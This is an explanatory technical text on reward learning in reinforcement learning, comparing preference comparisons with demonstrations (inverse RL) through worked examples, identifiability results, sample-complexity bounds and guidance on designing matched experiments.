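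We can apply this to the robot that crosses a park by road or over the grass. Suppose the teacher sees ten pairs of clips, each showing one road crossing and one grass crossing, and prefers the road in eight. As before, a single weight w is the reward for taking the road, so P(road preferred) = e^w / (e^w + 1), and the loss is

−8 · log P(road preferred) − 2 · log(1 − P(road preferred))

The loss is lowest when P(road preferred) = 0.8, which gives w = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Maximum-entropy IRL found the same weight from ten demonstrations, eight of which took the road. The weights match because, with only two options, taking a route and preferring it are the same choice, and both models give the road odds of e^w to 1.

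With more than two routes, the calculations differ because the denominator in maximum-entropy IRL covers every possible path, while the Bradley–Terry denominator covers only the two clips that the teacher saw. Fitting a reward in maximum-entropy IRL therefore requires knowing or estimating what else the expert could have done. Fitting one to comparisons is ordinary classification and requires no planning or practice in the environment, although the agent still needs practice to learn a policy from the reward.

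The plain formula gives obvious mistakes almost no probability. If clip A is ahead by 10 and the teacher presses the wrong key, that answer adds 10 to the loss and can distort the reward. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. The same mistake then adds only about 3 to the loss. The assumption also changes the reward inferred from the other answers. In the park example, random answers now account for part of the teacher's inconsistency, so the fitted weight rises from ln 4 to ln 5, or about 1.61.

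Christiano and colleagues fitted another reward directly to each clip's true total to see how much information comparisons lose. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, even though the totals contain more information. The totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the experiment reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither kind of data was consistently better.

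### How long the clips should be, and when to ask

A single frame of cart-pole shows the pole's angle but not whether it is falling. Longer clips give the teacher this context, but if the teacher prefers a ten-second clip, the program can't tell which moments led to the preference. In Christiano and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, longer clips were more informative per comparison but less informative per frame, and single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same results. Very short clips also didn't save the teacher much effort, because people need a moment to understand what they are seeing. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to the clip, which was 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

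Clips usually start from different situations, which can mislead a teacher. One clip might begin with the pole upright and the other with it already falling, a difference that the agent's actions in the clips didn't cause. For Atari, teachers were told to ignore how the agent got into its situation and judge only what happened on screen.

Timing the questions involves a trade-off, because the policy needs a sensible reward from the start, but the reward must also stay accurate as the policy changes. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained agent, then asked for the rest at a rate that fell to half its initial value after 2 million steps and a quarter after 6 million. For Atari, they fitted the reward to only the latest 3,000 answers so that old clips of clumsy play wouldn't outweigh new ones.

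Asking throughout training also lets the teacher correct mistakes in the reward. In cart-pole, early clips of falling poles don't show how the teacher would judge a cart that balances its pole perfectly while drifting towards the end of the track. The learned reward for drifting is therefore a guess at first, and if it is too high, training pushes the agent to drift more. Drifting then appears in the new clips, the teacher prefers carts that stay near the centre, and the program corrects the reward. A fixed set of early comparisons can't provide this correction, whereas new questions cover the states the agent visits as it learns, including those it visits only because the reward is wrong.

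However, the teacher can only compare behavior the agent has tried, so poor exploration limits comparison learners too. The first clips are often hard to compare because an untrained agent fails in much the same way every time. PEBBLE, a 2021 method from Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel, has the agent practice without a teacher first, rewarding it for reaching unfamiliar states. This gives the teacher more varied clips to compare. PEBBLE also recalculates the rewards in its stored experience whenever the learned reward changes, so the agent can keep learning from that experience.

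### Which pairs to ask about

An agent produces far more pairs than any teacher can judge. Picking pairs at random is simplest, but many of those pairs have obvious answers. Christiano and colleagues instead trained an *ensemble* of three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the answers. They drew ten times as many pairs as they needed and asked the teacher about those for which the networks' predictions differed most. They also used the average of the networks' outputs as the reward for training the agent.

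In their own test of this method, picking pairs by disagreement did worse on some tasks than picking them at random. One possible reason is that disagreement is only a rough guide to how informative an answer would be. If one network gives clip A a 51% chance of winning and another gives it 49%, they predict different winners, but the answer will hardly help to choose between them because both predictions are close to even. If the chances are 95% and 5%, the answer will nearly settle which network is right.

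*Information gain* measures this difference. It is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if we knew which network was right:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

H is the entropy in bits, which is 1 for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. In both examples the average prediction is 50%, so the first term is 1. The networks that predict 51% and 49% are each almost completely uncertain, so the gain is close to zero. Those that predict 95% and 5% each have an entropy of 0.29, so the gain is 0.71 bits. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes related methods, such as choosing the question that rules out the most candidate rewards, choosing questions in batches, and asking for rankings of several clips.

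Information gain needs many plausible rewards to average over, and training a separate network for each is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, avoid this with a method called PreferenceEKF. It keeps one probability distribution over the weights of a single network and draws as many sample networks from it as it needs. A distribution over all the weights (more than 4,000 even in their small network) would be unwieldy, so the method restricts it to 200 directions:

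1. Train the network briefly on eight answered comparisons, and find the 200 main directions in which its weights moved.
2. Draw 100 sample networks that differ only along these directions.
3. Ask about the pair with the highest information gain.
4. Update the distribution with an *extended Kalman filter*, a standard tool for tracking an uncertain quantity, which makes a larger correction when the answer is more surprising.
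5. Return to step 2.

The filter needs only the newest answer, whereas the rival methods retrain on all of them. Zhou and Biyik compared it with four rivals on 12 standard control tasks, asking 60 questions after the initial eight. PreferenceEKF ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks and predicted the teacher's answers significantly better. It was about as accurate as the strongest rival, a sampling method, but took 12 minutes instead of about 13 hours.

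Most of this advantage comes from learning more from each answer rather than from asking better questions. PreferenceEKF did slightly better with chosen questions than with random ones, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.077). The ensemble gained much more from choosing its questions. Policies trained on the different methods' rewards performed about equally well, so better predictions didn't produce better agents.

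The main experiments used simulated teachers, who gave wrong answers roughly 5–15% of the time. When Zhou and Biyik used comparisons from a crowd of real people, none of the methods predicted the answers well, and choosing which questions to ask didn't improve any of them. All the clips came from stored recordings, so the tests don't show how well the method would work when it has to ask about the behavior of an agent that is still learning.

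### Turning ratings into comparisons

Comparisons interrupt the teacher, who has to stop watching the agent and study pairs of clips. Ratings are easy to give while the agent is running, but their scale drifts. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) try to get the benefits of both by collecting ratings and converting them into comparisons afterwards.

Ji and Chen started from data that an earlier system, GUIDE, had collected from 50 people. Each person watched an agent play three simple games (bowling, finding treasure, and hide-and-seek) and continuously rated it on a scale from −1 to 1. GUIDE added these ratings to the game's own sparse reward. It also trained a network to predict the ratings, and this network supplied them after the person left. Ji and Chen found nearly identical stretches of behaviour that the same person had rated very differently at different times. A network trained on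 both ratings can do no better than predict a value between them.

Pref-GUIDE compares ratings only within a window of ten consecutive ratings, which covers five seconds, and assumes that the person's standards don't change in that time. Ten ratings form 45 pairs, and in each pair the clip with the higher rating counts as preferred. If the ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. The window then moves forward by one rating, and the program uses a Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward network to all the pairs. The pairs contain no more judgement than the original ratings, but they leave out the drift in the person's standards. They also include no direct comparisons between early and late behaviour, so the network has to infer how the two compare from clips that resemble each other.

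Ji and Chen then let the agents continue training without a person. With ratings from the 15 people who scored highest on a set of cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. Removing either the short window or the margin for ties lowered performance. With ratings from all 50 people, however, Pref-GUIDE did slightly worse than GUIDE at finding treasure, so converting the ratings didn't make up for careless ones.

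A second version trains one reward network per person, has all 50 networks vote on every pair, and uses the share of votes as μ in the loss. This version did best in every game, whether agents started from the top 15 people's sessions or from all 50. At finding treasure and at hide-and-seek, it also beat a detailed reward hand-written by experts. But each agent benefits from the ratings of 50 people, so the results are weak evidence of what a single teacher can achieve.

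## How much demonstrations and comparisons reveal about the reward

In the park example, which had two routes, demonstrations and comparisons led to the same reward. With more routes, a teacher who demonstrates one chooses it over all the others, while a comparison involves only two clips. A demonstration therefore usually reveals more than a comparison, but this advantage has limits, and comparisons can reveal some things that perfect demonstrations never do.

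### One model for both kinds of data

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe both kinds of data with a single model. They treat whatever the teacher does as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the teacher is more likely to choose an option with a higher reward:

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here r(c) is the return of the behaviour that option c stands for, the sum runs over every option the teacher had, and β measures how reliably the teacher picks the best one. At β = 0 the teacher picks at random, and at very large β the teacher almost always picks the best option. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model when the options are two clips and β is 1, and the maximum-entropy model of demonstrations when the options are all possible paths.

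The model also covers less direct feedback, as long as the program can translate each option into behaviour. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen to have it stay where it is rather than carry on.

Jeon and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of data with a robot that has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug. The reward has three unknown weights, for staying off the rug, for keeping it clean and for reaching the goal. If a teacher compares a path over the rug with a path around it and picks the path around, the choice rules out every reward that favours walking on the rug. It reveals nothing about the goal, because both paths reach it. If the teacher demonstrates the path around the rug instead, the learner can also infer that this path is better than those that stop short of the goal or graze the rug, so one demonstration gives information about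 all three weights.

The larger set of options is also a risk, because the learner has to assume which options are in the set. If a driver took the slow road without knowing that the fast one was open, a learner that counts the fast road among the options will wrongly infer that the driver dislikes it.

### Counting bits

Suppose a robot's route consists of ten turns, each to the left or right, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible routes. If each is equally likely to be the best, and the teacher always shows the best one, a single demonstration carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most 1 bit, and the learner needs at least ten comparisons to match the demonstration.

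Both figures are upper limits. If the reward depends only on the number of left turns, the best route is either all left or all right. The demonstration then reveals only whether left turns are better than right turns, which one comparison could also reveal. The demonstration carries its full 10 bits only if knowing the best turn at one junction gives no clue about the others.

A second demonstration from the same start adds nothing, because a perfect teacher shows the same route again. A teacher who sometimes errs still reveals something by repeating the task, as the eight-to-two split in the park showed. Comparisons can keep adding information for longer. The learner can ask whether a wrong turn at the third junction is worse than one at the seventh, and continue until it has ranked all ten junctions by importance. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, so the ranking contains up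 to 21.8 bits and takes at least 22 comparisons in the worst case. The perfect demonstration reveals nothing about this ranking, since the teacher never takes a wrong turn.

The ranking is useless while the robot can follow the best route, but it helps when roadworks force the robot to choose which wrong turn to take. A new demonstration given after the roadworks began would also help, because the teacher would have to make the same choice.

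Jeon and colleagues tested how quickly demonstrations and comparisons stop revealing much about the reward. They used 25-by-25 grid worlds, in which three weights determined the reward from each square's colour, and a simulated teacher who made no mistakes. In each of ten rounds, the learner made the query it expected to rule out the most rewards. Demonstrations ruled out a great many at first and then very few, while comparisons started more slowly but kept ruling out more. A learner that could choose between them did best with demonstrations early on and comparisons later. On new grids, it lost less reward than a learner restricted to demonstrations.

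### The volume of rewards that remain

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measure the same contrast geometrically. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher never errs. Every judgement that one path is at least as good as another then gives an inequality:

w · (f(better path) − f(worse path)) ≥ 0

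Here w is the vector of unknown weights, and f gives the discounted total of each feature along a path. Each inequality divides the space of possible weights in two and rules out one side. Larian and colleagues consider only weight vectors of length 1 or less, and measure ambiguity by the volume of the region that satisfies every inequality.

A comparison gives one inequality that the reward must satisfy, while a demonstration gives many, because at every step it shows that the expert's action was at least as good as each alternative. A five-step route with four possible moves per step gives up to 15 inequalities, though some may follow from others.

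Larian and colleagues first gave the learner five queries of each kind in a small grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the smallest volume of possible reward weights, followed by comparisons. Physical corrections of the robot's path and emergency stops left larger volumes. The team then varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random samples for each number. A single demonstration left a narrow range of possible weights, and further demonstrations hardly reduced it. Comparisons left a wide range at first and came close to demonstrations only from about 15 queries.

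With unlimited data the order changes, and comparisons leave the smallest volume. The proof has two parts:

1. Anything a demonstration reveals, some comparison reveals too. A demonstration shows that the expert's path is at least as good as every other path from the same start. A teacher who answers all possible comparisons will also have compared those pairs, so any reward that fits all the comparisons fits all the demonstrations.
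2. Some comparisons reveal more. Take two flawed paths, such as the routes with one wrong turn at the third or the seventh junction. Some rewards fit every demonstration but rank these two paths the wrong way round, and a direct comparison eliminates them.

The second part requires at least one pair of flawed paths whose ranking the demonstrations do not determine, which Larian and colleagues assume explicitly. This assumption fails when the reward depends only on the number of left turns, because a demonstration then determines the ranking of all paths.

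The paper's claim that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows is a result about unlimited data. In its measurements, demonstrations left the smallest volume of surviving weights at every budget up to 20 queries. The test also used only two features, so the surviving weights always form a wedge, and two well-placed cuts are enough to determine both edges. A reward with dozens of features could behave differently. The budget also counts each demonstration or comparison as one query, however long it takes.

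In those tests the program drew its queries at random. Larian and colleagues also studied examples chosen by a teaching algorithm that knows the true reward. The algorithm first picks the environments that offer the most new inequalities, then the most informative demonstrations or comparisons within them. They tried it on two families of 50 grid worlds, one with lava to avoid, and held back ten worlds of each family for testing. With examples chosen this way, demonstrations and comparisons both led to almost no loss of reward in the unseen worlds. Demonstrations needed fewer environments, on average 4.3 compared with 6.3 in the plain grids and 5.5 compared with 7.5 in the lava grids.

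Random teaching did worse with both kinds of data. Random comparisons were particularly uninformative in the lava grids, because the two paths rarely differed in whether they touched lava. A person who can't state the true reward can't pick examples as this algorithm does, so the algorithm's results are a best case. A learner that chooses its own questions should usually do better than random teaching but worse than this algorithm.

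More feedback from one environment can't always replace feedback from another. If every route through a park crosses exactly one bridge, neither demonstrations nor comparisons in that park reveal how much the teacher dislikes bridges. Larian and colleagues prove more generally that if some combination of features is the same for every path in one environment but varies in another, even unlimited feedback from the first may not rule out rewards that fail in the second.

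### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

Some ambiguity about the reward comes from the kind of data rather than the environment. In the simplest case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any expert, as Zhao, Wang and Bai point out in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). Modeling the teacher as noisy removes this case. Under a zero reward, such a teacher would act at random and prefer each of two clips half the time, so any consistent pattern in the data rules out that reward.

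Other rewards are harder to tell apart. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes to a reward leave each kind of data unchanged. Three of these changes matter most here.

*Rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A perfect teacher behaves the same way whether the penalty for a fall is 1 point or 100. A noisy teacher makes fewer mistakes when the differences in reward are larger, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the scale if the learner knows β. If β is unknown, the learner can't distinguish a careful teacher with small rewards from a careless one with large rewards.

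*Potential shaping* adds a term to the reward, γh(s′) − h(s), like the one that AIRL tries to separate from the goal. Ignoring the discount, this could mean giving the robot 5 points whenever it arrives at the park's pond and taking 5 away whenever it leaves. A complete crossing earns the same total as before, so demonstrations can't reveal the change. Comparisons of short clips can, because a clip that stops at the pond keeps the 5 points, but only if the teacher judges a clip by the reward earned within it. A teacher who also gives credit for how promising the last frame looks would put a shaping term into the learned reward.

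*Redistribution* moves reward between the chance outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a robot that crosses an icy path falls half the time. One reward gives 0 whatever happens, and another gives +10 for staying upright and −10 for falling. Crossing is worth 0 on average in both cases, so an expert acts the same way under either reward. If new tyres then reduce falls to 10%, crossing is still worth 0 under the first reward but +8 under the second. Comparing a clip of a fall with a clip of a safe crossing would have distinguished the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that, where the odds have changed, a reward inferred from demonstrations can assign an action any average value. The proof applies only if the reward can depend on the outcome of a step, not just on the current state and action.

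The table gives their results for unlimited data and clips of any length. "Open" means that the data can't detect the change.

| Data | Rescaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Always enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, perfect expert | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| Demonstrations, noisy expert with known β | Settled | Open | Open | Yes |
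| Comparisons, perfect teacher | Open | Settled | Settled | No |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry teacher with known β | Settled | Settled | Settled | Yes |

The last row slightly overstates what comparisons reveal when the clips are the same length, as they usually are. Adding the same constant to the reward for every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the teacher's answers don't change. These comparisons therefore can't determine the constant, and neither can AIRL.

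The "no" in the third row may be surprising, since perfect answers seem better than noisy ones. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, give an example with three outcomes, which we can think of as a delivery that arrives early, on time or late. The teacher always prefers early to on time and on time to late. One road always gets the delivery there on time, while a shortcut makes it early half the time and late the other half. Two sets of rewards fit every answer the teacher could give:

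| Early | On time | Late | Average for the shortcut | Better road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.25 | On-time road |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | +0.25 | Shortcut |

Perfect comparisons of outcomes reveal the order of their rewards but not the gaps between them, and a choice between gambles depends on those gaps. A teacher who follows the Bradley–Terry model would reveal the gaps by answering inconsistently, because the larger the gap, the more often the teacher prefers the better outcome. This teacher would prefer early to on time in 62% of answers with the rewards in the top row, and in 73% with the rewards in the bottom row.

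A perfect expert also resolves the problem with one demonstration, by taking one of the roads. Larian and colleagues' proof that comparisons reveal everything demonstrations do therefore doesn't carry over to environments with chance outcomes. The proof relies on a demonstrated path being better than every other path from the same start, but when outcomes depend on chance, an expert can make a good choice and still end up on a bad path. Their experiments used only environments without randomness.

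Noisy answers reveal the gaps in reward only if the learner has the right model of the noise. Suppose the teacher prefers arriving early to arriving on time in 70% of answers, and arriving on time to arriving late in 80%. The Bradley–Terry model turns these rates into gaps of 0.85 and 1.39. Wang and colleagues construct another plausible curve that turns the same rates into gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. The ratio between the gaps differs slightly between the two models, which changes whether the learner would take a shortcut that is early 61% of the time and late otherwise.

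### When the remaining ambiguity matters

Skalse and colleagues' test gives a yes or no. Either all the remaining rewards serve the purpose equally well, or they don't. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this test treats a tiny difference like a disastrous one. They measure the ambiguity by how much it could cost:

uninformativeness = min over decisions x of [ max over remaining rewards r of loss(r, x) ]

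For each possible decision, such as a choice of policy, we find the reward, among those that fit the data, under which that decision loses the most. We then pick the decision whose worst loss is smallest. If that loss is acceptable, the data are good enough, even though many rewards still fit them.

In the delivery example, suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the teacher has ranked the three outcomes perfectly. Always taking the same road can lose up to 0.5, either on the shortcut if on time is worth as much as early, or on the on-time road if on time is worth no more than late. Tossing a coin between the roads limits the loss to 0.25, so 0.25 is the uninformativeness of the comparisons for this decision. A demonstration by a perfect expert would reduce it to zero, since the robot can copy the expert's choice.

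The same demonstration may reveal much less about what to do after the shortcut's odds change. The usefulness of a set of demonstrations or comparisons therefore depends on whether the learned reward has to reproduce behaviour in the same environment, train an agent in a new one, or predict what the teacher would prefer. Most existing algorithms pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data, whatever its intended use, and train on it as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli's alternative requires a search over all the rewards that fit the data, and they give an efficient algorithm only for estimating how strongly the teacher would prefer one policy to another.

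### How many queries are enough

Real data are limited, so theorists have also asked how much is enough. Zhao and colleagues studied this for IRL, and Wang and colleagues for comparisons. Both consider environments small enough to list all S states and A actions, with episodes of H steps and an allowed error of ε. Both conclude that their problem is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, but their bounds measure different quantities.

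Zhao and colleagues let the learner explore the environment while, at each step, the expert gives the action they would take. The learner has to recover the whole set of rewards under which the expert is optimal, because finding just one is trivial (a reward of zero everywhere qualifies).

Wang and colleagues only want one near-optimal policy. Their method places an interface between the teacher and a standard training algorithm. Whenever the algorithm needs the reward for an action, the interface takes these steps:

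1. It checks whether all rewards that still fit the teacher's answers nearly agree about this action. If they do, it returns the agreed value without asking.
2. Otherwise, it asks the teacher many times to compare the action with a fixed reference.
3. It converts the share of wins into a reward, returns this value, and discards the candidate rewards that don't fit.

The number of comparisons therefore depends on how hard the reward is to determine, and doesn't grow with the length of training. But the method needs an independent answer each time it repeats a question, and a person who remembers their last answer would repeat it.

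The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | All rewards that fit the expert | One near-optimal policy |
| What the teacher gives | The expert's action at every step | Which of two single actions earns more immediate reward |
| Sufficient episodes | H⁴S²A / ε² | H³SA / ε² |
| Sufficient comparisons | None | H²S²A² / (α²ε²) |

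The quantity α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a gap in reward into a probability of preference. A flat curve makes learning slow, because a teacher who prefers the better option 99.99% of the time reveals little about how much better it is. For single actions with rewards between 0 and 1, the Bradley–Terry model gives an α of about 0.197, so 1/α² is about 26. If the teacher compares whole episodes whose returns differ by up to 10, α can fall to about 0.000045, which raises 1/α² to nearly 500 million.

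With 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, the formulas give 2 million episodes for IRL, and 20,000 episodes plus about 1 million comparisons for interactive learning. These totals can't be compared directly, because each of Zhao and colleagues' IRL episodes includes ten answers from the expert, while Wang and colleagues count the teacher's answers separately from the episodes. The two papers also define the error ε differently. Wang and colleagues use it for the final policy's shortfall in return, while Zhao and colleagues use it to limit the error for every policy under every reward in the recovered set.

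Even if they used the same units and the same goal, two upper bounds couldn't show which method needs less data, because an upper bound only proves that some number of queries is enough, and fewer might do. To show that demonstrations require more data, we would need a proof that every method using them needs at least some number of demonstrations, and a method that reaches the same goal with fewer comparisons than that. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound of about H³SA · min(S, A) / ε² episodes, but only for recovering the whole set of rewards, which an agent doesn't need in order to perform the task.

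Abbeel and Ng's older bound applies to a goal closer to Wang and colleagues', since it gives the number of demonstrations needed to come near the expert's return. But the bound is very loose and assumes that a designer has already supplied the right features.

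## Designing a comparison under matched conditions

These bounds can't tell us which approach needs less teaching for a particular task, so someone has to train agents both ways and compare them. The comparison is fair only under *matched conditions*, in which everything but the source of the learned reward is equal. With simulated teachers, the protocol has eight steps:

1. Choose an environment with a known true reward and episodes of fixed length.
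2. Choose one policy-learning algorithm and one limit on environment steps for both learners.
3. Give both the same reward network with the same inputs.
4. Build a demonstrator and a judge from the same true reward.
5. Choose several teaching budgets for each.
6. Tune both learners with equal effort.
7. Train both, along with three reference agents, on new random seeds.
8. Score the final policies on the true reward.

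AIRL is a natural choice of IRL method for this experiment because, like a method that learns from human comparisons, it produces a reward that a new agent can train on.

### Equal conditions for both learners

Ordinary cart-pole fails at step 1, because an episode ends when the pole falls. An agent with a learned reward of +1 for every step, whatever happens, would learn to balance the pole without any teaching. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library that contains both kinds of learner, warns that episodes of varying length leak information about the reward in this way, and by default the library stops with an error if it finds them. In a fixed-length version of cart-pole, every episode runs to step 500 even if the pole falls, and the agent gets no reward after a fall.

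The limit on practice should be set in steps, not episodes. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes one agent that explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode and another that reaches the goal in 100. In the second episode, the first agent may look like the faster learner, although it has had about 100 times as much practice. Every step the agent takes counts towards the limit, including exploration before the teaching starts and steps taken only to produce clips.

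Both reward networks should also receive the same inputs. Letting AIRL's reward see actions as well as states roughly doubled its score in Fu and colleagues' running task, so a mismatch in inputs could easily outweigh the effect of the teaching. AIRL should keep its shaping term, which is part of the method, even though a comparison learner has no counterpart to it.

Sharing one codebase removes another source of difference between the methods. *DERAIL* (2020), which introduced a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, found that performance depended heavily on implementation details.

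Equal tuning effort is harder to define. *Buzz, Choose, Forget* (2025), a study of bee-like decision making, used b for every method's tuning budget, but b counted training epochs for GAIL and environments for the comparison learner. GAIL's error was the same at b = 1, 10 and 50, while the comparison learner's fell from 120 to about 105, so an equal b hardly meant equal effort. A better rule is to give each learner the same number of complete training runs with different settings. In one experiment, *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) instead tuned the learning rate on a competing method and used that rate for every method. This protects against favouring one's own method, but the chosen rate may not suit the others.

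Two methods given the same number of tuning runs can still use different amounts of teaching. Thirty runs can all reuse the same 20 demonstrations, but if each run needs 1,400 comparisons of its own agent's behaviour, the teacher makes 42,000 comparisons before the real experiment begins. A simulated teacher can make them without human effort, but if the teacher is a person, they should count towards the budget.

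### Two teachers from one true reward

The simulated judge is simple to build because it needs only the reward formula. It adds up the true reward over each clip and prefers the higher total, perhaps with some random mistakes. The simulated demonstrator is usually a policy that has already trained on the true reward, often for as many steps as the learner will get, so its demonstrations pass on the results of that training. An experiment should report how long the demonstrator trained and what return it reached. Repeating the test with demonstrations from a half-trained policy is also useful, since an expert may not be available for a real task.

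The two methods also differ in when the teaching arrives. Demonstrations are collected before training, whereas the default in the imitation library's *Preference Comparisons* is to collect 10% of the comparisons at the start and the rest during training. A third group of agents, which learn from comparisons of stored clips collected before training, can separate the effect of timing from that of the kind of teaching. These agents differ from the IRL agents only in the kind of teaching, and from the interactive agents only in its timing.

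The stored clips should show varied behaviour, or this third group will do badly for the same reason Christiano and colleagues' early comparisons did. In *RLHF-Blender*, which describes a software system for experiments with human teachers, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) suggest using recordings from agents of different skill levels. They generally prefer stored recordings because training an agent while a person answers can require careful synchronization. Stored clips also let every participant judge the same behaviour, whereas in live training each person's answers change what they see next.

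### What counts as an equal amount of teaching

Suppose one agent learns from 20 demonstrations of 500 steps each, and another learns from 1,400 comparisons, each between two 50-step clips. The demonstrations contain 20 × 500 = 10,000 steps, while the teacher making the comparisons views 1,400 × 2 × 50 = 140,000. There are 70 times as many comparisons as demonstrations, and the comparisons involve 14 times as many steps.

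Measuring teachers' time gives a third answer. If a demonstration takes one minute, including resets and failed attempts, and a comparison takes five seconds, the demonstrations take 20 minutes and the comparisons about 117 minutes, roughly six times as long. These times are assumptions, but the table shows how much the choice of unit matters.

| Unit | Comparisons equal to 20 demonstrations | Demonstrations equal to 1,400 comparisons |
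|---|---|---|
| Items | 20 | 1,400 |
| Steps recorded or viewed | 100 | 280 |
| Minutes, on the assumed times | 240 | 117 |

Matching the number of items would give the comparison learner 20 answers, which carry at most 20 bits. Matching minutes would give it 12 times as many answers. The choice of unit can therefore strongly influence which method performs better.

No unit suits every purpose. Counting items is easy, but it gives a 500-step performance the same weight as a single key press. Counting steps doesn't reflect how varied the steps are, or that a demonstrator chooses an action at every step while a judge gives one answer per 100 steps. Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank note that keeping only some steps from many recordings tends to cover more situations than keeping a few whole recordings, even though both reduce the data. Minutes come closest to measuring the effort of teaching,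 but they depend on the task and the equipment. If steering a robot arm took five minutes per demonstration, the 20 demonstrations would take 100 minutes, almost as long as the 1,400 comparisons.

It is best not to rely on a single exchange rate between demonstrations and comparisons. An experiment could train agents on 1, 5, 20 and 50 demonstrations, and others on 50, 200, 700 and 1,400 comparisons, then plot the true score against the budget for each method. Readers could then convert the budgets into their own costs and see which method scores higher for the amount they can spend. Testing at only one budget could mislead, because the gap between methods can change quickly as the budget grows. With five demonstrations of a simulated two-legged walker, Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's GAIL agents scored 5,110 and their behavioural cloning agents scored 909. With 25 demonstrations, the scores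 were 5,056 and 4,956.

### The policy from the loop or a new one

Once training ends, each learner has a policy and a reward, and we must decide which to test. The simplest option is to score the policy that trained while the reward was changing. But AIRL pushes this policy towards the expert's behaviour throughout training, so it can score well even if the final reward would train another agent poorly. A comparison learner's policy has likewise benefited from earlier versions of its reward.

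The alternative is to freeze each reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. This tests the reward itself and can expose its errors in states the first policy never reached. The new policies need the same number of training steps, and AIRL's frozen reward should leave out the −log π term because that term depends on the old policy.

Someone who wants a working agent in the same environment needs the first test, and someone who plans to reuse the reward needs the second. Comparing AIRL's retrained policy with the other learner's original policy would serve neither purpose. Researchers who can run both tests should report both.

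### Three reference agents

A return of 1,500 means little without knowing what else is possible in the environment. Three further agents provide a scale:

- One trains on the true reward, with the same algorithm and number of steps as the learners.
- One clones the demonstrations, without learning a reward.
- One acts at random.

The random agent marks the bottom of the scale. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022), in *imitation*, the paper that introduced the library, rescale returns as follows:

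normalized score = (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

On a simulated ant, their random agent scored −356, the expert 2,408, AIRL −110 and cloning 1,953. AIRL therefore covered only 9% of the gap between the random agent and the expert, while cloning covered 84%.

The cloned agent scored above 1,500 on the same task, so the expert's demonstrations contained enough information and AIRL, which scored −110, had failed to use it. Without the cloned agent for reference, if a comparison learner had scored 1,500, the gap would have looked like strong evidence that judging behavior trains agents better than demonstrating it. Fu and colleagues had reported good results for AIRL on an ant task, though they used their own version of the environment.

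Comparison with the agent trained on the true reward shows how much performance is lost by using learned rewards, but that agent's score isn't always an upper limit. In Arulkumaran and Ogawa Lillrank's one-legged hopping task, it scored 2,087 after 3 million steps, while GAIL scored 3,518 after 1 million steps with five demonstrations. The demonstrations came from a separate expert dataset and probably led GAIL to behaviour that the other agent hadn't found by trial and error. When this happens, the demonstrator's own return is a better maximum for the scale.

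### How many runs are enough

Running the same method twice can produce very different agents, because their networks start with different random weights and they gather different experience. Patterson and colleagues describe a case where about 5% of the runs of DQN, a standard algorithm, failed badly. Ten runs have a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of including no failures, so an experimenter would probably overestimate the average and think the method reliable. In this case, about 20 runs were enough for accurate confidence intervals, and 30 for an accurate mean.

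If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, the usual 95% confidence interval for the mean is

mean ± t · s / √n

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t depends on n. With three runs, t is 4.303 and the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side. With ten runs, t is 2.262 and the interval extends about 0.7 standard deviations to each side.

Scores with occasional failures are not bell-shaped, and Patterson and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap* as the default way to calculate a confidence interval. A program draws n scores at random from the n results, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the means form the 95% confidence interval. The bootstrap can't make up for very few runs. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and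 colleagues (2021) found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs. They also advise calculating an interval for the difference between two methods when their separate intervals overlap, because overlap alone doesn't show whether the methods differ.

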